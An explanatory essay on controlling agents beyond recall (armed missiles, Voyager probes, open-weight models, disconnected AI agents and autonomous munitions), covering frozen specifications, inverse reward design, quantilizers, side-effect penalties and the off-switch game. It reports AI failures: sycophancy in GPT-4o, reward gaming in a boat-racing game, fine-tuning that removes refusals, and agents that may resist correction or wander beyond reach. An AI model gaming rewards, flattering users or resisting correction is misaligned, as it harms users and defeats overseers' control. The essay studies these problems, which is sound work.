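# How to specify, stop and limit agents that cannot be recalled after release

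## What it means for an agent to be beyond recall

An agent is beyond recall when it goes on acting after its makers have lost the power to bring it back. Examples include missiles, naval mines, space probes, AI models that anyone may download, and programs that keep working after their connection has dropped. "Agent" here loosely means anything that carries out a task without a person steering it from moment to moment, and "makers" means both the people who build it and the people who send it out. An agent's release is the moment they can no longer bring it back, such as when a missile is launched, a mine is laid, a model is published, or a remote program loses contact.

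Even two copies of the same machine can differ a good deal in how much control survives release. On 1 November 2023, an unarmed Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, developed a fault during a test flight from Vandenberg in California, and the Space Force unit that runs the range destroyed it over the Pacific (The Electric, *ICBM test launch terminated*, 2023). In an earlier test, controllers sent destruct commands to a missile that was already far out over the ocean, northeast of Roi-Namur in the Marshall Islands (Air Force Global Strike Command, *Minuteman III destroyed during test launch*). Nobody could do the same to a Minuteman carrying a nuclear warhead. The physicist Sherman Frankel wrote in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that a range safety officer can abort a missile test with a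 destruct button, but armed missiles have none. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) found that this was still true, and that planners had deliberately left out a destruct link for fear that an enemy might use it.

The test missile and the armed missile are the same machine, or very nearly. The Air Force takes its test missiles from the three operational missile wings in turn, and the one it launched on 20 May 2026 came from Malmstrom in Montana (The Electric, *AFGSC completes test launch, using unarmed Malmstrom missile*, 2026). *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes a US Strategic Command instruction that test weapons should form, over the long term, "a true random sample of the deployed force". Apart from the missing warhead, the important difference is that the test missile has an explosive charge on its airframe and a radio channel that can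 set it off.

### Five powers

Before release, an agent's makers can usually observe it, which means finding out where it is and what it is doing. They can also send it new instructions, abort its task, retrieve it, and prevent other people from copying or altering it. Release may end all five of these powers or only some of them, and using one word for all these cases causes much confusion.

Strictly, recall means bringing the agent and every copy of it back under its makers' control. Abort only stops the agent, as when the range officers ended a flight in 2023 and got back nothing but data. Correction means changing an agent's instructions while it is still working. Like a remote abort, it needs a command link, which is a channel through which an authorised person can send orders. A link that carries only a destruct signal allows abort but not correction. Expiry needs no link because something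 inside the agent, such as a timer, stops it. An agent that is far beyond recall may therefore still be open to correction, or may accept no orders but still be certain to stop at a set time.

One of the four cases that recur below is the published weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make up the model.

| After release | Observe | Send new instructions | Abort | Retrieve | Prevent copying or alteration by others |
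|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed ballistic missile | From outside, by radar and satellite | No | No | No | Yes, in effect: nobody else can reach it either |
| Deep-space probe | Yes, hours late | Yes, hours late | Yes, hours late | No | Yes, in practice |
| Published model weights | Indirectly and in part | No | No | No | No |
| AI agent out of contact | Not until contact returns | Not until contact returns | Not until contact returns | Often, once contact returns | Depends on who controls the computer |

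The missile is the extreme case of how quickly an agent can pass beyond recall. While it sits in its silo, its crew can inspect it, retarget it or take it out of service, but minutes later they can do none of these things. By Allen and Levin's account, its engines burn for about five minutes, and then it coasts for twenty to twenty-five minutes on an arc governed only by Newtonian mechanics. It can still be observed from outside. Frankel noted that American early-warning satellites could see American launches as well as Soviet ones. Because the designers cut armed missiles off from all radio contact, no outsider can tamper with one in flight, but the makers can't correct or abort it either.

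NASA cannot retrieve its two Voyager space probes, but its engineers can still operate them remotely. JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026) records that on 17 April 2026 they switched off one of the instruments on Voyager 1, launched in 1977, to save power. When one of that probe's computers began to produce unreadable data in 2023, the team commanded it to transmit the contents of the computer's memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reports that they used this readout to trace the problem to a small corrupted portion of the memory. Voyager 2 received an update to its onboard software in the summer of 2026, KQ2 reported.

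The powers can also fail separately. *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Voyager 1 kept broadcasting its carrier signal but with no data in it, so engineers knew the probe was transmitting and little else about its condition. The team had eventually corrected a similar fault before, and the project manager was confident of getting the data back.

### Weights, open models and AI agents

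The two remaining cases require a few definitions. An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the program's outputs are useful. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or an API, an interface through which other people's software sends requests to the developer's machines. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training code and data private or attach licence conditions.

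Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. It costs far less than training from scratch, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, and it is the main reason people want open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the examples of adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for that purpose are now in circulation.

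Casper and colleagues also give a fairly close parallel to the two Minutemen, using two models from the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

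Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, they note, the developer can do none of this to that copy. A developer that also serves the model from its own computers keeps full control of the served version. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues counted the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use among five distinctive properties of open models, a list that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adopts. The other three are broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run and adapt a model locally. These three make open models worth having, but no one has found a way to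 grant them in full and still be able to rescind access and monitor use.

Developers can still observe some of what happens after release. They can watch for abuse of similar models that they host and infer that the released model is being abused in the same way. They can also study altered versions that people post in public, or embed a fingerprint in the weights to recognise descendants later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes such methods and acknowledges that they do not close the gap in monitoring. People who run private copies of a model can keep them hidden.

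Whether an agent is beyond recall depends on who is trying to recall it. Nobody can alter a missile in flight, including its makers. The developer of a model with published weights likewise cannot alter the copies that others hold, but anyone who holds a copy can stop it by switching off the computer, retrain it, or put it to a use the developer never considered.

Release does not have to be deliberate. If thieves copied a private model's weights, the model would be as impossible to recall as a published one, and it would lack any precautions a developer takes before publishing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

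In computing, an AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition. A person can ordinarily still step in while the agent is connected. Losing contact is a further step, and its effect depends on where the model runs. Many agents call a model on a developer's servers at every step, so they stop working if the connection drops. An agent that has its model's weights on the same machine can continue without a connection.

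When the connection comes back, the operator may regain all five powers. The operator can read the log, change the instructions or shut the agent down, provided that the agent has not been copied elsewhere in the meantime. This is the only one of the four cases in which release is usually temporary. But regaining control of the agent does not undo its actions. Any emails it sent while disconnected have already gone out, and any files it deleted are lost unless somebody kept a backup.

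### A matter of degree, and of time

Makers' ability to recall an agent is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a seven-step scale of access to AI models, from those that outsiders cannot access, through hosted applications and APIs, to those whose weights, data and code are freely available to everyone. Control shrinks along this scale, but unevenly. At one of the middle steps, customers can fine-tune a model through an API and alter its behaviour, sometimes for the worse, but the host can still detect abuse and cut them off. Control drops sharply at the next step, when outsiders obtain the weights.

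Time complicates matters further, since a stop order that arrives after the harm is no stop order. Let N be the time from the start of the trouble until someone with authority notices it, D the time that person takes to decide, and S the time the order takes to arrive and have its effect. Let H be the time from the start of the trouble until the harm is done. The power to abort or correct is worth something only if

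N + D + S < H.

Voyager 1 passed a distance of one light-day in November 2026, so news of a fault takes 24 hours to reach Earth and the reply takes another 24. "We can't do anything fast," Foust quotes the project manager as saying. Controllers on Earth cannot correct a fault that could ruin the spacecraft within two days, however good the radio link. They can still manage the probes because the main problem, a dwindling power supply, develops over years. The team spent parts of May and June on tests before rearranging Voyager 2's heaters on 9 July 2026, KQ2 reported, even though each exchange with that probe takes about 40 hours. The change left enough power to run three instruments for longer than expected, according to JPL's *NASA Engineers Help Prolong Voyager 2’s Science Mission* (2026).

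A missile leaves little time for a recall order. Brown and Lewis point out in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that an intercontinental missile crosses between Russia and the United States in less than thirty minutes, and not all of that time would be usable even if the missile carried a receiver. Frankel warned against relying only on destroying the missile during its engine burn, because detecting a launch, establishing that nobody had authorised it and sending the order could easily take longer than the burn. Allen and Levin explain that hot plasma around the re-entering warhead blocks radio for most of the last minute of flight. A receiver would be far more useful on a cruise missile, which takes hours to reach its target.

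A developer can completely recall published weights by deleting the file before anyone has downloaded it. Once downloads begin, the chance of a complete recall shrinks quickly. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million downloads a month, or about seventy a minute, though many of those must be repeat downloads by the same users. Websites that host a model can still take it down, which deters casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But existing copies remain, and attempts to withdraw published models have failed for that reason.

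So operators may be able to correct an agent's slow problems but not its fast ones, even over the same link. Where the inequality fails, or where no link exists, whatever keeps the agent acceptable has to be in place before release. People have tried many measures, including instructions drafted to last, limits on where and for how long a weapon may act, inspections before launch, permission that lapses without renewal, timers, fallback routines for a lost signal, and safeguards trained into the weights themselves. Some of these have been used for decades, while others have had only a few years of laboratory tests. The question is which of them have worked once correction was impossible, and for what kind of agent.

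## Writing instructions that will never be revised

An agent's frozen specification consists of all the instructions, limits and trained dispositions that it carries at release and that its makers cannot later change. Formally, it is a policy, a function from what the agent observes to what it does. A frozen specification can still allow the agent to adapt. A missile's guidance computer responds to its sensors, and a program may keep learning from experience, but the makers decided before release how it would respond or learn.

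### What correction is worth

Let x stand for what the agent observes after release and y for anything further that its makers find out. A frozen specification can make the agent's action depend only on x. Makers who keep a command link can make it depend on x and y together. Let F be the best expected value that any frozen specification can achieve, and C the best that makers can achieve with the link. Then

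value of correction = C − F ≥ 0.

The difference cannot be negative, because makers who receive y can ignore it and let the agent carry on as before. Decision theorists use the same reasoning to prove that free information never has a negative expected value.

This holds only if correction takes no resources and expecting it does not change how the agent behaves. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole in which the expectation does change behaviour. An employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to learn about the job, so an employer can gain by staying too uninformed to interfere. This exception could matter for an AI system that acts strategically, but it would matter little for a naval mine.

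Suppose a release gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 500 with probability 0.05. Its expected value is 9.5 − 25 = −15.5, so the makers should not release the agent, and F is 0, the value of doing nothing. Now suppose they could recall the agent in 90% of the bad cases, with no false alarms, and that a recalled agent neither gains nor loses anything. Or suppose they have no link to the agent but can build in a check that aborts the task in 80% of bad cases and 5% of good ones.

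| What the makers have | Expected gain | Expected loss | Value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after release | 9.5 | 25 | −15.5 |
| Recall | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Onboard check | 9.0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Both, if recall still catches 90% of what the check misses | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The onboard check is part of the frozen specification because the makers write it before release. It raises F from 0 to 4.0, and the value of correction falls from 7.0 to 8.5 − 4.0 = 4.5. Good instructions can therefore replace part of what correction provides. But if the check caught fewer than about 64% of bad cases, with the same rate of false alarms, the release would not be worth making.

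A recall link may also add risk, because an enemy could seize it. If that enemy could then cause the full loss of 500, recall would be worse than the onboard check once the chance of seizure rose above about 0.6%.

All these figures depend on somebody knowing what a bad case looks like. Engineers can build checks for problems they have imagined, or for general signs that would also accompany problems they haven't. Cases that nobody wrote down remain a problem.

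### Gaps in the instructions

People who write contracts also struggle to cover every case in advance. A complete contingent contract would fix the reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report that economists and legal scholars have for decades considered such contracts impossible to write in most situations. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties cannot think of everything, and each further term takes effort to work out and draft. Some conditions are too hard to describe or impossible for a court to verify. AI designers face similar problems. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the race.

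Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or expect a court to supply the missing term. Either plan needs somebody who can step in later. So a gap that makes sense in an ordinary contract, or in the specification for a model that its developer hosts and can update, is a defect in a frozen specification.

The damage from a gap in the instructions can also grow with time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. In the paper's example, the owners of an online platform care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The platform's value is the sum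 of four scores, one for each attribute, and the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each score at 5. An algorithm that maximises only revenue and engagement would raise those two scores to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. A platform that began with scores of 2, 3, 6 and 7, a total of 18, could improve for a while but would end up worse off than it started.

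"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off without limit. The main conditions are that something people value but the objective omits can fall far enough, and that no possible gain elsewhere would make up for the fall. In the paper's model, people benefit if they can update the objective at regular intervals, but they lose that option once the agent is released. The result concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, so an agent that is short-lived or optimises weakly may stop while people are still better off than when it started.

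Makers may not see the trouble coming in tests. The usual way to train a chatbot is to learn a reward from people's judgments of its answers and then train the model to score highly on that reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward r as a mixture,

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer truly is, s is some other feature that happened to earn approval, and α is the weight on the true part. It includes a simple example in which the reward looks like a good predictor during training, yet optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that some failures of this kind appear only under powerful optimisation, so a trial with a weaker system would not reveal them.

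People cope with incomplete contracts partly through unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for the boxes. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention the vase either walks around it, knowing that, by law or custom, breaking it will bring damages, a lost job or embarrassment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI will need some similar way of consulting norms outside its stated reward. They think a list of norms loaded in advance would not be enough, because the right answer varies too much with the circumstances. For example, breaking the vase wouldn't matter if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless those patients considered the vase sacred.

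A frozen agent can have some ability to reason about norms, and developers of current AI models try to shape that ability with long written rules. But after release, no one can punish the agent or tell it that a norm has changed. A court can still punish its makers, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand but doesn't repair an agent already released.

### Rules or standards

Legal scholars have argued at length over how much to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it forbids before anyone drives. A ban on dangerous driving is a standard, because a court decides what it forbade after somebody has driven. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the level of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be crude or very fine-grained.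 Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Rules also tend to forbid some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones.

By this definition, a frozen agent cannot follow a standard. If its makers instruct it to avoid disproportionate harm, no court will define that phrase in time to guide it. The agent will apply the phrase according to the dispositions it had at release, so its makers have in effect written a rule without knowing exactly what it contains.

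That may still be the better choice, because the phrase can cover situations that no list would include. The makers can learn part of its content by testing how the agent applies it to many invented cases, but they can't refine it case by case after release, as courts do. An explicit rule is safer for things that an agent can measure reliably, such as its position or the time elapsed, and most limits that armed forces set on weapons before release are of this kind. Rules also take less effort per use when thousands of copies will face the same situation, since the makers write them once.

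### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Makers who doubt their instructions can delay the release. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar decision about whether to develop wild land when the development is irreversible and its costs are uncertain. It shows that preserving the land for now has an extra value, because the decision-maker may learn something in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

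Release is irreversible by definition, so the argument applies well here. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500. Releasing it today has an expected value of 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. If a year of tests would expose 90% of the bad cases and clear all the good ones, releasing it next year is worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4, before counting any loss from the delay. The makers should therefore wait, even though releasing today has a positive expected value, unless the delay reduces the value by more than 4.5.

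The argument for delaying release is weakest where it assumes that waiting brings information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anybody developed the land. If a fault appears only in real use, a year of laboratory testing may not reveal it. An AI developer can partly avoid this problem by hosting a model for customers before publishing its weights, so that users expose faults while the developer can still fix them. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some conclusions about option value change when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop. A navy, for example, could lay a few mines and watch them before laying the rest. A developer cannot publish weights gradually in this way, because one download is enough to produce any number of copies.

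### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Makers may write an agent's goal wrongly however long they wait, and some researchers have tried to build agents that allow for this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She chooses a reward function, a formula for scoring the robot's behaviour, that works well on maps of grass and dirt. After release the robot meets lava, for which her formula gives no sensible score, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight in.

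Inverse reward design treats the formula as evidence about what she wanted. For each goal that she might really have had, the robot works out how well the formula would have served that goal on the training maps. If V is that value, the probability that she would have written this formula is proportional to

exp(βV),

where β expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal. Goals that penalise lava and goals that ignore it lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so the formula gives the robot no reason to favour either. The robot ends up uncertain about lava in particular, while remaining fairly sure about grass.

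Uncertainty about the goal does not by itself change what the robot does. If it maximises expected reward, it averages the possible goals, and the average is another fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible goals and choose the route that scored best on the most pessimistic of them. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took its given reward literally, even in a version where it had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because some lava was likely to be labelled as target, and the cautious one because it was harder to infer the goal from behaviour planned on the sorted squares than from behaviour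 planned on the raw readings.

Inverse reward design needs no command link, so it suits a frozen agent better than most methods. But the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. The inference also fails if the true goal is not among the candidates, or if the designer chose badly even for the training conditions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true goal and comes close to serving it in training. Worst-case planning needs a baseline to compare routes against. If that baseline is the robot's initial state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure, which is sensible on the ground but doesn't help an aircraft in flight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer, whom a frozen agent cannot consult.

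### Choosing among ordinary actions

An agent could also optimise less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by likelihood. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

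The safety guarantee takes two lines. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability and scales up the remainder, so it picks any action a with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. Multiply both sides by the harm that each action does, add up over all actions, and the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful for this to hold.

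With q = 0.01, the multiplier is 100. If one ordinary action in a million causes a loss of 500, the expected loss per choice is 0.0005 for ordinary behaviour and at most 0.05 for the quantilizer. A maximiser has no such limit, because it picks the harmful action every time if that action scores best. But if one ordinary action in a hundred is harmful, harmful actions could make up the entire top 1%, and the guarantee gives no protection. In the example of a gain of 10 against a loss of 500, the makers break even when about 2% of cases are bad. To be sure of staying below that with q = 0.01, they need a base distribution in which fewer than about one action in 5,000 is harmful.

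The risk also grows with the number of choices. If one ordinary action in a million causes such a loss, the agent's chance of causing one is at most one in 10,000 per choice. A widely copied agent that makes a million choices could therefore cause up to a hundred such losses on average.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilizing gives the best available guarantee. He split true performance into the stated reward and a hidden part that people's demonstrations convey. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden part can lower true performance by any amount but raise it only by a limited amount. If the hidden part could raise or lower it without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

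His experiments gave mixed results. He gave agents faulty goals in three simulated tasks. In one, he rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, which taught the maximiser to fall over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee.

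The base distribution is the main difficulty. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. For current language models, the obvious candidate is a model trained to predict what people write. Developers already do something related when they penalise a model during training for moving far from such a predictor, as measured by KL divergence. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this restraint becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian model of the trusted person. Roughly, the predictor cannot rule out much in an unfamiliar situation, so it leaves some probability on actions the person would never take. They judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show exactly this failure, though their experiment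 with a language model suggested that the result matters in practice. A frozen agent is likely to meet more unfamiliar situations the longer it operates, and nobody can give its predictor new examples.

Long tasks are the other difficulty, because the multipliers compound if the agent quantilizes afresh at every step. Three steps at q = 0.01 could make a harmful sequence a million times more likely than in ordinary behaviour. The agent can instead rank whole plans and pick once, which restores the factor of 100, but then somebody must know how likely an ordinary person would be to follow each plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm. It does this by replacing the unknown harm with an unknown penalty added to the reward, which in effect assumes that the harms of different steps are independent. Much real damage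 does not fit that assumption because it comes from steps that are harmless individually.

### Penalties for side effects

Makers can also charge the agent for disturbing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline,

where β sets how heavily disturbance counts. A suitable β stops the agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds but still lets it break eggs for an omelette.

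The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one small simulated world, it took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. It collected a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the projected consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that step.

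How the penalty measures deviation also matters. If it depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore counted how many other states the agent could no longer reach. Another measure, attainable utility, tracks how well the agent could still pursue a set of arbitrary goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested this measure in large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. They found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal prevented many side effects while only modestly reducing performance on the task.

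These penalties look well suited to an agent that nobody can correct, but one standard justification for them depends on correction. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse an agent that will learn its true goal at some later time. Until then, the best policy balances the average of the possible goals against the agent's ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be right. If the chance of learning the true goal is p at each step, the penalty for losing that ability has a weight of

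p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 the weight is 1/9, and at p = 0.01 it is 1/99. For a frozen agent, p is zero, so the penalty disappears. The best the agent can then do is maximise the average goal.

Side effects can still do harm, because the owner still wants the vase and other people have their own uses for the options that an agent destroys. The makers can therefore include a penalty, but they have to set its size before release and defend it as part of what people want. They can no longer justify it as a way to protect those options until they give the agent a better goal. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli also warn that an agent that keeps its options open may do so by resisting correction, or may wander too far away for anyone to reach it.

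### Why the off-switch game does not carry over

Waiting for a person's approval is another way for an agent to handle an uncertain goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. If U is the plan's value to the person, acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows U allows the plan only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of either alternative.

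If acting gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 500 with probability 0.05, its expected value is −15.5. Switching off is worth 0 and waiting for the person's decision is worth 9.5, so the robot does best to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem about free information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive.

The whole advantage comes from that answer. If the response has nothing to do with U, as when lightning might strike the robot, waiting is worth only some mixture of E[U] and 0 and cannot beat the better of the two. A poor judge also weakens the case. A car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Once the command link is gone, there is no answer at all, and the robot is left with

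max(E[U], 0).

In the example, the agent would switch itself off. If it put the chance of disaster at 1%, it would act, because E[U] would be 4.9. Its uncertainty no longer gives it any reason to hold back, and the outcome depends on whether the estimate it had at release was right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does not remove this difficulty. It treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task, but its model still includes a variable for the person's command.

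An AI agent that has lost contact only temporarily is in a better position, because it may still get an answer. If it can postpone a risky step until the connection returns, and the loss from the delay is less than 9.5, waiting remains the best of the three choices in the original example. The agent can then do work that is easy to undo while it waits.

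## Limits on target, place, time and number set before a weapon is released

When armed forces launch a weapon that will choose its own target, they give it a specification that they cannot change afterwards. The commander first judges the situation at one place and moment, for example that certain vehicles belong to the enemy, no civilians are near them, and destroying them is worth the risk. The commander cannot put that judgement into the weapon, and instead has to set a target description, a boundary on the map, a time to stop and a maximum number of attacks so that anything the weapon does within those limits is acceptable.

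Describing a target loses much of the precision of selecting a particular one. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, separates weapons that attack targets an operator has selected from autonomous ones, which select targets themselves once activated. A weapon set to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than a particular formation of tanks. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A "fire and forget" missile is exempt from this review if its crew launches it so that its seeker will probably find only the targets they chose. A small enough area and a short enough time can therefore make a type of target almost as specific as a particular one.

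### A box on the map

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensors find a target and then dives into it. For example, a commander has seen enemy tanks in a wood beside a village. She launches five munitions, set to attack tanks inside a three-by-four-kilometre box between 14:00 and 14:40. Each can strike only once, because striking destroys it. At 14:02 jamming cuts the radio link.

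| Limit | Changes it catches | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type: tanks | Cars and people on foot enter the box | Civilians gather beside a tank; a crew surrenders; friendly tanks arrive; the software takes a tractor for a tank |
| Area: the box | The tanks drive into the village | Anything that changes inside the box; false navigation signals that shift the box itself |
| Time: 40 minutes | A ceasefire begins at 15:00 | A ceasefire begins at 14:10 |
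| Number: five strikes | A fault that would otherwise repeat all day | The first five mistakes |

Only the target type limits what the munition may attack. The other limits restrict how long, how widely and how often a mistake can happen. Suppose the tanks have left, 50 civilian vehicles an hour cross the box, and the software mistakes one vehicle in 500 for a tank. In forty minutes a munition would examine about 33 vehicles and have about a 6% chance of attacking one of them. In ten hours it would examine 500, and the chance would be 63%. If traffic is spread evenly, doubling the area increases the risk as much as doubling the time. Launching five munitions doesn't provide five independent checks, because they run the same software and will tend to make the same mistake.

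Tighter limits also let more real targets escape, so a commander has a reason to loosen them. Directive 3000.09 accepts this trade-off. It calls for unintended attacks to be kept to an acceptable level, and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. These were probably the first deaths caused by fully autonomous drones. The drones' Ukrainian maker said that operators launch them and know that "everything will be dead" inside the area they chose. If that is accurate, the area was nearly the only limit on whom the drones killed, and the operators needed to be sure that nobody other than the intended targets was inside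 it.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It had been programmed to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, and forensic analysis showed that it flew without any link to its operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. A target description would not have prevented this, because it restricts only what a weapon may aim at, not what it hits by accident along the way.

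### The duty to cancel an attack

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attacker's duties continue after the order to attack. Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must cancel or suspend the attack if it later becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it.

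Nobody can perform the duty in Article 57(2)(b) with a weapon that accepts no orders after release. Yet armies lawfully fire artillery shells, which cannot be recalled either. One possible explanation is that nobody is legally required to do the impossible, so Article 57 applies entirely to the decision to launch. On this reading, the commander must consider whether the attack will still be lawful at the last moment the weapon could strike, allowing for whatever may change in the meantime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports a related view among some lawyers, that existing law is adequate because whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for these precautions.

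The reply is that such a forecast may be easy for a shell that flies for a minute and impossible for a drone that circles for hours. Suppose that changes serious enough to make an attack unlawful happen at random, at an average rate of h per hour. The chance of at least one such change within T hours is

1 − exp(−hT).

If the commander will accept a chance of at most p, the longest permissible window is

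T = −ln(1 − p)/h.

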